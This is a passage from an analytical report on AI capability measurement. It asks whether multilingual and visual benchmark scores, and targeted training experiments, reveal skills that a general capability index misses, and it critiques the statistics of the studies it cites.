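Models also scored low on the native questions in several South and Southeast Asian languages. The best score by any model was 70% in Sundanese, 63% in Meitei Manipuri and 59% in Burushaski, and guessing would give 50% in each. However, the questions differ between languages, so some of these gaps may come from harder questions.

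The best score in Galician, a close relative of Portuguese, is 31.7% on INCLUDE-2.0 but at least 80% on each part of *Global PIQA*. Exam questions are harder than common-sense questions, but a gap this large suggests that INCLUDE-2.0's Galician questions or answer key are faulty. If so, Galician's low rank correlation of 0.556 is not evidence that it needs a separate skill.

Scores can stop tracking general ability even when they are well above the floor. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) scored 23 models on linguistic ability in many languages. By this report's own calculation, the models' ranking in Russian correlates at 0.92 with their ranking in Slovak and at −0.03 with their ranking in Skolt Sami, a very small language of northern Finland. The Skolt Sami scores run from 62 to 80, and some of the models that rank highest in Russian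 are near the bottom. This could reflect a real difference in skill or a flaw in a small test, and a second Skolt Sami test would be needed to tell which.

Human preferences vary by language too. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analysed votes from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Among the 15 languages with the most votes, a model could rank in the top few for one language and well below that for another. Low-resource languages are unlikely to be among the 15, and rankings for languages with fewer votes are noisier.

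### Why models lose different amounts

Training data is the most obvious cause. Azime and colleagues found that African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the more than four billion documents in FineWeb-2, a public collection of non-English web text, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%. If every developer trained on the same web text, this scarcity would lower every model's scores in much the same way and produce a level gap. It produces a residual when developers mix, filter or add data differently. Uppadhyay and colleagues think such choices almost certainly explain the leftover pairing effects, but developers rarely publish the details needed to check.

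Models also differ in how they cut text into tokens, the short strings they read and write. A vocabulary built mainly from English breaks other languages into more and smaller pieces. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compared how many tokens different models need for the same text, relative to English:

| Language | Gemma 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
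| Swahili | 1.70 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Yoruba | 2.07 | 2.15 | 2.34 | 2.35 |
| Amharic | 2.47 | 3.05 | 5.16 | 9.67 |

Llama 3.1 needs almost four times as many tokens as Gemma 4 for Amharic, which has its own script. A model that uses more tokens reaches any limit on answer length sooner. In the *Global PIQA* tests, GPT-5.4 exceeded its token budget on 1–3% of responses, mostly in lower-resource languages, and the researchers had to rerun them with less reasoning. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the average effect of token counts on reasoning tests was close to zero, but the effect differed between models by about 6 points for a typical difference in token counts, so some models cope much better than others with a language that is split into many tokens.

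A model's internal processing is more consistently linked to its scores. Uppadhyay and colleagues measured how similar each model's internal activity is for a sentence in English and for its translation. Models scored higher in languages they processed more like English. Each additional standard deviation of similarity was associated with 6.5 more points on knowledge tests and 9.4 more on reasoning tests. This is a correlation, and better training data could raise both the similarity and the score.

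Models built for particular regions or for many languages can also rank differently in English than in other languages. In Romanou and colleagues' results, Mistral 7B beats Apertus 70B, a Swiss model built for many languages, by 47.8% to 43.9% on the English translations, but Apertus leads by 38.5% to 35.7% in the original languages. A multilingual focus doesn't guarantee a smaller drop from English, though. Aya Expanse 32B, from Cohere's multilingual series, scores 7.1 points lower in the original languages than in English, whereas Gemma 3 27B loses only 0.8. Lugha-Llama, which its developers adapted to African languages, had the lowest African-language score in the AfroBench-Lite comparison. These models differ in more than their language training, so these comparisons can't show what extra training on one language would do.

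A model may also understand a language but not know the place where people speak it. Romanou and colleagues separated questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics, from those that require knowledge scarce outside the local community. Claude Opus 4.7 trailed Gemini 3.5 Flash by 4.1 points on the universal questions and 8.2 points on the local ones. These two leading models therefore differ more in local knowledge than in language ability.

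Every kind of model failed on some questions about local facts. The models as a group did no better than guessing, in either the original language or English, on about 34% of the regional questions from Ghana and 30% of those from Nigeria, compared with 13.6% for all countries. These questions lower every model's score, so they widen the level gap without creating a residual.

Weak language ability still explains most of the remaining errors. Of the regional questions they answered correctly in English, models got 9% to 58% wrong in the original language, depending on the model. For questions unrelated to any region, the failure rates were within 6 points of these. If missing local knowledge were the main cause, the two rates would differ much more.

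Among open-weight models, those with more parameters answered more questions correctly, but Romanou and colleagues found no clear evidence that size narrows the accuracy gap between English and the original language.

### Do questions behave the same way after translation?

Comparing models across languages also assumes that translated questions still measure the same thing. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this on two benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave 102 models MGSM, a set of 250 arithmetic word problems in 11 languages. They gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven of its 42 languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

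They fitted IRT curves separately in each language and checked whether the questions kept the same order across languages. One version of the model estimated only difficulty, a second added discrimination, and a third also added guessing. The table gives Kendall's W for the third version.

| Question parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU, range over six subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.52 | 0.52–0.66 |
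| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.18 | 0.17–0.28 |

If the orderings were unrelated, W would average 0.09 for 11 languages and 0.14 for seven, so discrimination barely carries over between languages. A question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Swahili. Estimation noise probably doesn't fully explain this, because estimates from two halves of the models agreed strongly within each language.

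Dhar and colleagues then picked the most informative half of the questions in one language and used it to rank models in another. For MGSM, this ranking had a median correlation of 0.95 to 0.96 with the ranking from the full test in the second language, measured on models left out of the fit. For Global MMLU, the correlation was 0.88 when they chose questions by difficulty alone, 0.78 when they added discrimination and 0.73 when they added guessing. Choosing questions by their properties in English can therefore distort a ranking in another language, even if the models' abilities in the two languages correspond perfectly.

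Question difficulty in Swahili and Telugu matched other languages least. The correlation in question difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian, but only 0.29 between French and Swahili and 0.19 between French and Telugu. After adjustment for each language's overall difficulty, about 48% of MGSM questions and 32% of Global MMLU questions became significantly harder or easier relative to the rest of the test. The share reached 69% for Swahili on Global MMLU, and 63% for both Swahili and Telugu on MGSM. Science and medicine questions changed less in relative difficulty across languages than questions in the humanities, business or social sciences.

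These results are more about the questions than the models. The study doesn't report how well a model's rank in English predicts its rank in Swahili, and the small models it tested may behave differently from the leading ones.

### How translation errors create false residuals

A mistranslated question usually lowers every model's score, but it creates a false residual when it affects some models more than others. Suppose translation changed the correct answer to 20 questions in a 100-question test, and two models each answer 90% of the other 80 correctly. One model reads the translation literally, gets all 20 wrong and scores 72%. The other recognises the English originals from its training data and answers those instead, getting 18 of the 20 right and scoring 90%. The 18-point gap comes from the second model's memory of the English test, not from greater skill in the other language.

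Such errors are common in raw translations. *Global PIQA* had native speakers correct every machine translation, which changed an average of 13% of the characters. Ekpeye needed 274 characters of changes per question. *Global PIQA* dropped one question about sugar because it depended on the difference between melting and dissolving, and at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. It also found two sets of native questions in which the labels for the right and wrong answers were often swapped.

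A model may also have an advantage on a test it translated. GPT-5.5 produced the English version of INCLUDE-2.0, and people did not check all of it. In English, GPT-5.5 scores 71.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 71.2%, but Gemini leads by 2.2 points in the original languages. This may be a coincidence, and nobody has tested whether models do better on their own translations.

### What capability indices include

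General capability indices mostly leave out low-resource languages. Epoch AI's list of benchmarks for its index includes none of the well-known multilingual exams. GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande, the older tests named in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, are all in English, as are the six benchmarks in the Hugging Face leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analysed.

An index made of English tests can't distinguish a model that is equally good in many languages from one that is good only in English. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B are less than 4 points apart on the English translations of INCLUDE-2.0, but Gemma leads by more than 10 points in the original languages. If an English-only index were used to predict scores on a Yoruba test, the residuals would include general multilingual skill as well as anything specific to Yoruba. The median correlation of 0.95 that Romanou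 and colleagues found between single languages and the multilingual average therefore probably overstates how well a general index predicts scores in any one language.

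## Is visual reasoning a separate ability?

A model has to interpret a picture before it can use what it knows to answer a question, just as it has to understand the language of a translated exam. A low score on picture questions may mean that the model reasons badly about space and shape, or only that it misread the picture. The general index includes some visual tests, so its errors in predicting scores on those tests are a place to start.

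### What the index gets wrong on images

On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, Claude models tended to score lower than predicted and Gemini models higher. The pattern was reversed on software repair. Ho and colleagues interpret this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

The two misses are not independent evidence, however. The fit gives each model a single capability value, chosen so that its misses roughly cancel out, so a model that scores far above its prediction on some tests must fall below it on others. Suppose a model performs like a 2.0 model on mathematics and images but like a 2.6 model on code. With one equally steep benchmark of each kind, its index comes out at about 2.2. It then appears to fall 0.2 units short on images, or about 10 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope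 of 2, although its visual ability is in line with its mathematics. Claude's strength in coding could similarly explain part of its shortfall on GeoBench. Recomputing the index without the coding benchmarks would show how much of the shortfall remains.

GeoBench also tests more than vision. To locate a photograph, a model has to know what road signs, plants and buildings look like in different countries. Google runs Street View, so it has an unusually large stock of photographs with known locations. If Gemini's lead came from data like that, it would be weak evidence of DeepMind's priorities for images in general.

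A newer test shows a smaller gap between the developers. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 questions about scientific images and tools to run code and inspect the images. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, two questions ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60%. With 161 questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the order at the top is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 59%. A residual on this test would therefore reflect both visual ability and skill at using tools.

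### The six factors of 2024

Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, tried to identify from data which skills visual tests share. They took four models that accept both images and text (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl), trained a separate copy of each model further on each of 23 tasks, and tested every copy on 29 tasks, including captioning photographs, reading book covers and charts, solving abstract puzzles and explaining *New Yorker* cartoons.

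They rescaled each result so that 0 meant the extra training made no difference, 1 meant it helped as much as the most helpful training task, and a negative number meant it did harm. Their table has a row for each of the 92 pairings of model and training task, whereas the leaderboard studies have a row for each finished model. The factors therefore describe which tasks' scores rise or fall together under training.

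Captioning and question answering followed one dominant factor, which Tiong and colleagues took to be general ability with images and text. To remove its effect, they fitted a model with that factor alone, used linear regression to predict the whole table from it, and subtracted the predictions. They then ran a second factor analysis on the residuals. Parallel analysis and another standard test both indicated six factors.

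| Factor | Tasks at one end | Tasks at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Captioning photographs | |
| 2 | Free answers, especially about text in images | Multiple choice |
| 3 | Free answers about ordinary photographs | Multiple choice |
| 4 and 5 | Reading words and numbers from images | Logical puzzles, and questions needing outside knowledge |
| 6 | Spatial relations between objects | |

Factors 2 and 3 mostly reflect the answer format. Answer length also mattered, as training on tasks with answers of more than 40 words lowered scores on tasks with answers of one to three words by an average of 0.90 on the rescaled measure, compared with 0.03 for training on other short-answer tasks. The analysis also did not detect any skill with humour shared by the two *New Yorker* tasks, because one is multiple choice and the other is free text.

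Tiong and colleagues analysed the free-answer and multiple-choice versions separately, and each set produced a factor for knowledge, one for reading text and one for general or spatial questions. Both versions use the same questions and pictures, so their agreement is only limited evidence that reading and reasoning are separate.

They also checked whether factors found in three of the models described the fourth. The reconstruction error was 14 for MiniGPT-4 and 16 for mPLUG-Owl, but 63 for LLaVA and 86 for BLIP-2. BLIP-2 was the strongest of the four before the extra training, with an average score of 47.6 against 22.6 to 29.5 for the others. Because the factors did not carry over to the strongest model, they are a poor guide to the models of 2026, and the study is now mainly useful for its method.

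Later work still finds that visual skill is uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 perceptual abilities with 2,876 questions. GPT-6 Astra had the best score in 11 abilities, Qwen 3.8 Max in five and Seed Evolving in two, and two of these models tied for first in each of the other three. The scores are too imprecise for this to be strong evidence of separate visual skills. Each ability has an average of 137 questions, so the difference between two models near 60% has a standard error of up to 6 points. Models of similar skill would swap places on some abilities by chance.

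### VisFactor and the structure of visual scores

*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisFactor, a benchmark that uses 20 visual subtests from a 1976 battery psychologists designed to measure separate mental abilities in people. The subtests include mental rotation, paper folding, finding a shape hidden in a pattern and recognising half-erased words. Yuan and colleagues changed the format so that guessing earns only 2.9% on average. Among the 39 models covered after a later update, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 55.9%, while university students averaged 78.8%.

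Models that score well on one subtest tend to score well on the others. The average correlation was 0.70 between subtests that psychologists assign to the same ability and 0.49 between subtests of different abilities. When Yuan and colleagues subtracted each model's average from its 20 scores to remove general capability, the correlation within an ability stayed positive at 0.23, while the correlation between abilities fell to −0.06. They see this as a sign that the benchmark measures distinct skills.

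Both numbers are less informative than they seem. Subtracting the average is enough to produce small negative correlations, because the resulting scores must add up to zero and so can't all be high at once. After the subtraction, twenty unrelated subtests would correlate with each other at about −1/19, or −0.05.

The 0.23 is an average over only 14 of the 190 possible pairs, and some of it may come from a floor effect. Three subtests test recognition of incomplete pictures or words, and no model scored above 25% on any of them. On two of these, GPT-5.5 scored 5% and 12.5%, which become −50.9 and −43.4 after subtracting its average of 55.9. The weakest model scored 5% and 0%, which become 2.6 and −2.4. GPT-5.5 therefore appears far worse than the weakest model on both subtests, and the two subtests correlate strongly, but only because GPT-5.5's high average was subtracted from two low scores.

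Answering habits also distort some models' scores. Yuan and colleagues asked several yes/no questions together with their negations. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B gave the same answer to both every time and so scored zero on three subtests, which helps to explain why the smaller 32B version beat it overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same on 85% to 90% of the pairs in those subtests. The total scores alone would make these models look unusually weak at vision.

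Comparing VisFactor with other visual benchmarks gives a confusing picture:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with VisFactor |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | Logic puzzles in pictures | 0.93 |
| MMMU-Pro | University questions with figures | 0.81 |
| VisualSphinx | Visual logic puzzles | 0.23 |
| GamiBench | Origami folding | 0.22 |
| OCRBench v2 | Reading text in images | 0.02 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | −0.49 |

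Yuan and colleagues treat the high correlations as evidence that VisFactor measures visual ability and the low ones as evidence that it measures something new. But GamiBench tests paper folding, which is also one of VisFactor's subtests. If a shared spatial skill existed and both tests measured it well, their scores should correlate strongly.

More likely, many of these correlations are too imprecise to interpret. Yuan and colleagues took the other scores from published papers, so some of the samples are small. If a correlation of 0.22 came from ten models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.48 to 0.75. The negative correlation with MathVista is especially unlikely to reflect a real relationship between abilities, because AI benchmarks so consistently correlate positively with each other.

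### Failing to see and failing to reason

One VisFactor subtest shows a line running from point to point across a grid, and the model must say where it ends. GPT-4o got every question right when Yuan and colleagues described the line in words, giving its starting coordinates and the direction of each segment, but it scored 6.2% when it had to read the same information from the picture.

A simple way to think about this is to suppose that a model has to succeed at two steps:

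chance of a correct answer = chance of seeing the necessary details × chance of reasoning correctly from them.

A model that perceives the details correctly 40% of the time and reasons correctly 95% of the time will answer 38% of the questions correctly. Improving its reasoning to 99% adds less than 2 points, while improving its perception to 80% doubles the score. GPT-4o's reasoning step was already perfect, and its failure came entirely from the perception step. When Yuan and colleagues made the marker for the line's starting point smaller, models' accuracy at finding that point fell from 92% to 68%. In a separate check with 20 lines at other angles, models reported every line as being at 45 degrees.

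Extra reasoning therefore shouldn't help much on tests that models fail because they can't see well enough. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's VisFactor score rose from 19.9% with reasoning switched off to 30.2% with reasoning at its highest setting. The score on one subtest, which involves choosing the diagram that shows how named groups of things overlap, rose from 3.3% to 96.7%. That subtest needs very little visual skill, and without it the overall gain shrinks from about 10 points to 6. Longer written reasoning lowered some models' scores on a few of the more visual subtests.

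Google found the same pattern in a benchmark of questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they solved only 85.8% of the families on all four attempts at all four variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks.

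The 73% depends on how the questions were chosen and how many of them are visual. A question family could enter the benchmark only if at least one of five models had failed its first question, so the benchmark concentrates on known weaknesses. If half the questions were visual, models would err on them at 2.7 times the rate for the others. If nearly three quarters were, the rates would be equal. The count also covers all 18 models, so the weaker ones contribute most of the errors. The finding about extra reasoning is more reliable because it compares the same models on the same questions at different settings.

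*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on 522 tasks that call for intuitive judgements about pictures. It attributed 53% of the failures to perception, 41% to inferring something the picture implies but doesn't show, and 5% to abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same cause, out of eleven. Shared failures like these mostly widen the level gap and add little to the residuals.

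Sorting errors this way involves judgement, since a model may overlook a detail because it reasoned badly about where to look. Still, the same explanation might apply to tests that aren't usually considered tests of vision. Wang, Huang and colleagues argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that models that take images as input struggle with ARC puzzles mainly because they misperceive them. If so, the "fluid intelligence" axis of the four-axis capability index, which rests on ARC-AGI and a visual physics test, may partly measure visual perception. Because ARC puzzles are coloured grids, researchers can write them out as numbers and compare a model's scores on the two versions.

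### How much of a visual test is text

Conversely, a model can often answer a question about a picture without looking at it closely. Suppose 40 of the 100 questions on a visual test require only general knowledge and the other 60 require vision. Model A gets 90% of the knowledge questions and 50% of the visual questions right, for a total of 66. Model B gets 60% of the knowledge questions and 65% of the visual questions right, for a total of 63. Model A ranks higher on the test although model B is better at the visual questions.

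The cleanest way to measure this is to run a benchmark with and without its pictures and see how far the score without them stays above chance. VisFactor provides some indirect evidence. Its subtest on diagrams and named groups, which depends mostly on understanding words, has a correlation of 0.91 with MMMU-Pro, a widely used visual exam. VisFactor as a whole correlates less closely with MMMU-Pro. This suggests that a model's rank on MMMU-Pro depends a good deal on its general knowledge and reasoning, although the 0.91 figure may come from a small sample.

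Yuan and colleagues also showed that models can turn pictures into words and then work with the words. One subtest asks models to match pictures with numbers, and nearly all the models score close to 100%. Yuan and colleagues built larger versions of it, with up to 80 pairs, and compared pictures of recognisable objects with abstract patterns of lines. These are the results with 80 pairs:

| Model | Recognisable objects | Abstract line patterns |
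|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen VL Max | 73.8% | 7.1% |

Models did nearly as well with odd but nameable pictures, such as a horse on the moon, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to have caused the drop. Language skills will therefore raise models' scores on a benchmark full of nameable objects, and a benchmark with abstract shapes will reveal weaknesses that the first kind misses.

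Some researchers now design questions on which text knowledge is a handicap. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) shows images with an unusual feature and asks about that feature. The three wrong answers are the ones common sense suggests, so a model that ignores the image should score below chance. Prior expectations interfered most with images on scientific and mathematical subjects. Models relied more on the image when the question was about physical properties.

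### One bottleneck or several

GPT-4o's results on the grid test are consistent with models being able to solve visual problems but being held back by a bottleneck at the input. Alternatively, models may lack specifically visual abilities, such as mentally rotating a shape, which a better view of the picture would not supply. Factor analysis of benchmark scores can't easily distinguish these explanations, because a bottleneck that limits some models more than others produces a visual domain factor, just as a separate visual ability would. A bottleneck that limits every model equally lowers all visual scores by a similar amount and leaves no residual.

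Comparing two generations of one company's models gives more of a clue, since easing a single bottleneck should raise scores wherever it had been the limit. GPT-5.5 scored much higher than GPT-5.1 on VisFactor as a whole, at 55.9% against 30.2%, but the gains were far from uniform:

| Subtest | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following a line across a grid | 25.0% | 90.6% |
| Finding the shortest route on a map | 12.5% | 87.5% |
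| Spotting a shape in a pattern | 18.8% | 70.0% |
| Recognising a rotated shape | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Recognising partly erased words | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Recognising incomplete objects | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Choosing the correct path through a network of lines | 12.5% | 0.0% |

Some of these subtests have as few as 20 questions, so small changes mean little. But the difference between gains of 45 points or more and no gain is too large to be luck. Whatever improved in GPT-5.5 helped it trace lines and locate points, but not piece together an object from fragments.

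The second skill doesn't simply come later on the same scale, either. Yuan and colleagues wrote software that generates new questions for 12 of the subtests. On these questions GPT-5.5 averaged 60.4% and GPT-4.1, a much weaker model, averaged 23.2%, yet GPT-4.1 scored higher on all three subtests of recognising incomplete pictures and words. A single scale of capability can't explain that reversal, unless GPT-5.5's longer reasoning lowered its scores on those subtests. Both models also took each test only once, so chance may have affected the results.

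The evidence so far favours several perceptual bottlenecks over a single visual ability that would raise all visual scores together. Models do lag behind people, as students beat the best model by 23 points on VisFactor. There is much less evidence on whether visual scores reveal differences between AI models that the general index misses. GeoBench results suggest that they do, but only for one kind of question, and coding scores confound the result.

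Researchers could settle more of this by repeating Yuan and colleagues' GPT-4o comparison on many models and several kinds of test. The drop in each model's score when it is given a picture instead of a written description would measure its visual perception, with its reasoning held constant. If models with a large drop on one test also had a large drop on the others, a common bottleneck would be the better explanation. If the drops were unrelated, visual perception would be a collection of separate skills, and no single visual index could represent them all.

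## Can one domain be improved without the others?

Researchers can test whether one skill can be improved without affecting the others by changing the training for one domain and measuring the effect on that domain and the rest. Scores from finished models can't settle this, because developers train their models on many skills at once.

### Two worlds with the same table of scores

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one ability drives every score, with a "contingent" one, where developers must work on each skill separately. AI history has precedents for both. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Language models trained to predict ordinary web text, by contrast, soon overtook programs built for particular language tasks.

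A table of scores can't distinguish the two worlds. Suppose three developers spend 10, 20 and 30 units on training, and each divides its money equally between chemistry and coding. In the deep world, total spending sets both scores, while in the contingent world, each subject's budget sets its own score. In both worlds, the developers rank in order of spending on both tests, and the tests correlate perfectly. The scores differ between the worlds only when a developer changes the split. If the biggest spender moved two thirds of its chemistry budget to coding, its chemistry score would stay the same in the deep world but fall to the smallest spender's level in the contingent world.

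Burnham counts "Claudiness", the leftover dimension in Epoch AI's component analysis, as slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but it would also make sense if each purchase improved many skills at once. Burnham suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark still follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual. The sample is also biased, because benchmarks on which top models do badly attract the most attention.

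A training experiment avoids these problems because it measures both the change in the targeted domain and the change elsewhere. The two would move together in a purely deep world, while the change elsewhere would be zero in a purely contingent one.

### Leaving a subject out of the training text

The cleanest experiments remove a subject from the training data and train a model from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text that a filter linked to hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same amount.

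The target was the biology section of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The unfiltered model reached about 50%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues also built two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. On the second version, the filtered models fell to chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no net loss on tests outside biology, which included 53 other MMLU subjects, common sense and text comprehension.

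This large, targeted change had almost no side effect, which would be impossible in a strictly deep world. Such a change is easier to achieve with facts than with skills, though, because general ability can't supply a fact that the model never read. The unfiltered model was also weak, so the general tests provide little evidence about harder kinds of reasoning.

Removing one subject from a model's training data can also lower its scores in a related subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medical content while trying to keep biology. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other sciences and in non-science subjects did not change.

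Removing individual medical tokens from the training data damaged biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss in medicine. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that trains medical knowledge out of the model instead of removing the text. This method also lowered performance in biology, but by less when it targeted only the medical tokens. Performance in the two subjects is therefore linked partly because they appear in the same documents.

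Rathi and Radford also expressed the loss in terms of training compute. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents instead of tokens gave a factor of about 30. Their models span much less than a 7,000-fold range of compute, so the larger figure was probably extrapolated from a trend line to below the smallest model. It is best read as "thousands of times", and it covers only one subject at small scale.

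### Adding chemistry

Raising a model's performance in one domain alone is harder than lowering it. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organisation FutureHouse built ether0 from an open model with 24 billion parameters. The team used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The 640,730 problems included predicting the product of a reaction and proposing a more soluble version of a molecule.

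On tasks with open answers, ether0 outscored every general-purpose model in the comparison, including OpenAI's o1. Those models are now old, but they were far ahead of ether0's starting model in general ability. The final training phase used 384 GPUs for four days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours, so a fairly small amount of compute raised these scores substantially.

ether0's gains closely followed its training problems, and they look more like improvements on particular tasks than a general improvement in chemistry. Only about 16,000 of the problems were multiple-choice, and ether0 scored 50.1% on that type of task, slightly below o1's 52.2%. Narayanan and colleagues don't expect it to do well in inorganic chemistry, because it trained mainly on organic molecules. They also had to train seven specialist models on separate groups of tasks and then merge them. Merging lowered some scores, which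 recovered only with further training.

Ether0's training removed the original model's general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Many benchmarks require an answer in a particular format, so the model's score on a general index would probably fall sharply even if it had forgotten no facts. A comparison of ether0 with its starting model would show a large chemistry residual, but part of it would come from the loss of these general abilities.

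### When training on one subject raises the others

In other experiments, reinforcement learning produced large gains in subjects it had not targeted. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained each copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from a single subject, then tested it on four subjects. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Training subject | Mathematics test | Science test (GPQA) | Logic test | Puzzle test |
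|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by about 20 points whatever subject the model was trained on, as they would in the deep world. Logic and puzzle scores mostly improved only with training on those subjects, as they would in the contingent world. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already absorbed a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and that practice on any subject brought it out.

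The science column overstates the transfer. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the untrained model scored only 8% to 11%, probably because it often failed to give an answer the grader could read. Training on mathematics raised the score to 19.6%, still below guessing, and training on puzzles raised it to 29.2%, just above guessing. Only the copy trained on science, at 36.9%, scored clearly above chance. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the model learning to finish and format its answers.

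The order of training mattered too. In a separate set of runs, a model trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, and further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%. When Yang and colleagues mixed mathematics, science and logic from the start, the model scored close to or above the single-subject models in all three subjects. A developer who trains on everything at once can therefore produce uniformly high scores even if some skills are separate.

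*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence of transfer because its starting model already scored well above guessing on GPQA. The researchers trained two copies of this 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
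|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the science score by 15 points and the programming score by 11. A developer could therefore raise its chemistry and biology scores without buying data in either subject, at least on questions that need long chains of reasoning. The medical exam score rose by less than 3 points, possibly because that exam depends more on facts, but one test is too little to be sure.

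The copy trained by imitation gained almost as much in mathematics and science as the other copy but lost 27 points on following instructions. Both copies were trained on the same mathematics problems, so the side effects depended on the training method as well as the subject. A change in post-training can create residuals unrelated to how much a developer invested in a domain.

### Teaching a model one language

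Developers usually adapt a model to a language by continued pretraining, which means training a finished model on more text in that language. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) tested four Japanese adaptations and their base models. The table shows the change in points after adaptation on translated school mathematics, a translated general-knowledge exam, and the average of three tests of Japanese culture.

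| Adapted model | Mathematics, English | Mathematics, Japanese | Knowledge, English | Knowledge, Japanese | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow 8B | −2.0 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +7.5 | +26.6 |
| ABEJA 32B | +3.6 | −43.2 | −2.4 | −3.1 | +14.3 |
| ELYZA 32B | −25.6 | −6.8 | −7.0 | +1.7 | +8.1 |
| Bakeneko 32B | +2.4 | +1.6 | +10.8 | +13.9 | −0.4 |

Swallow is the clearest case of one domain improving without the others. Its scores rose by about 7 points on translated Japanese tests and by far more on tests of Japanese culture, while its English scores barely changed. Its 2-point fall on the English mathematics test amounts to only five of the 250 problems.

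The other three cases are less clear. ABEJA lost 43 points in Japanese mathematics while improving in English. Training on Japanese text seems unlikely to have damaged its arithmetic in Japanese alone, so a change in how it writes its answers is a likelier cause. On the knowledge exam, Bakeneko gained about 11 points in English and 14 in Japanese. Bakeneko was instruction-tuned and its starting model was not, which may explain the gain in both languages.

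Takase and Honda then plotted scores against the amount of training for a larger set of models. Scores on translated tests rose with total training across all languages, while scores on Japanese culture rose with training on Japanese text. The trend lines explain about 60% of the variation, and this isn't a controlled experiment because the models come from different developers. If the pattern holds, scores on translated exams mostly reflect general capability, and scores on tests of local knowledge reflect how much a developer trains on that language.

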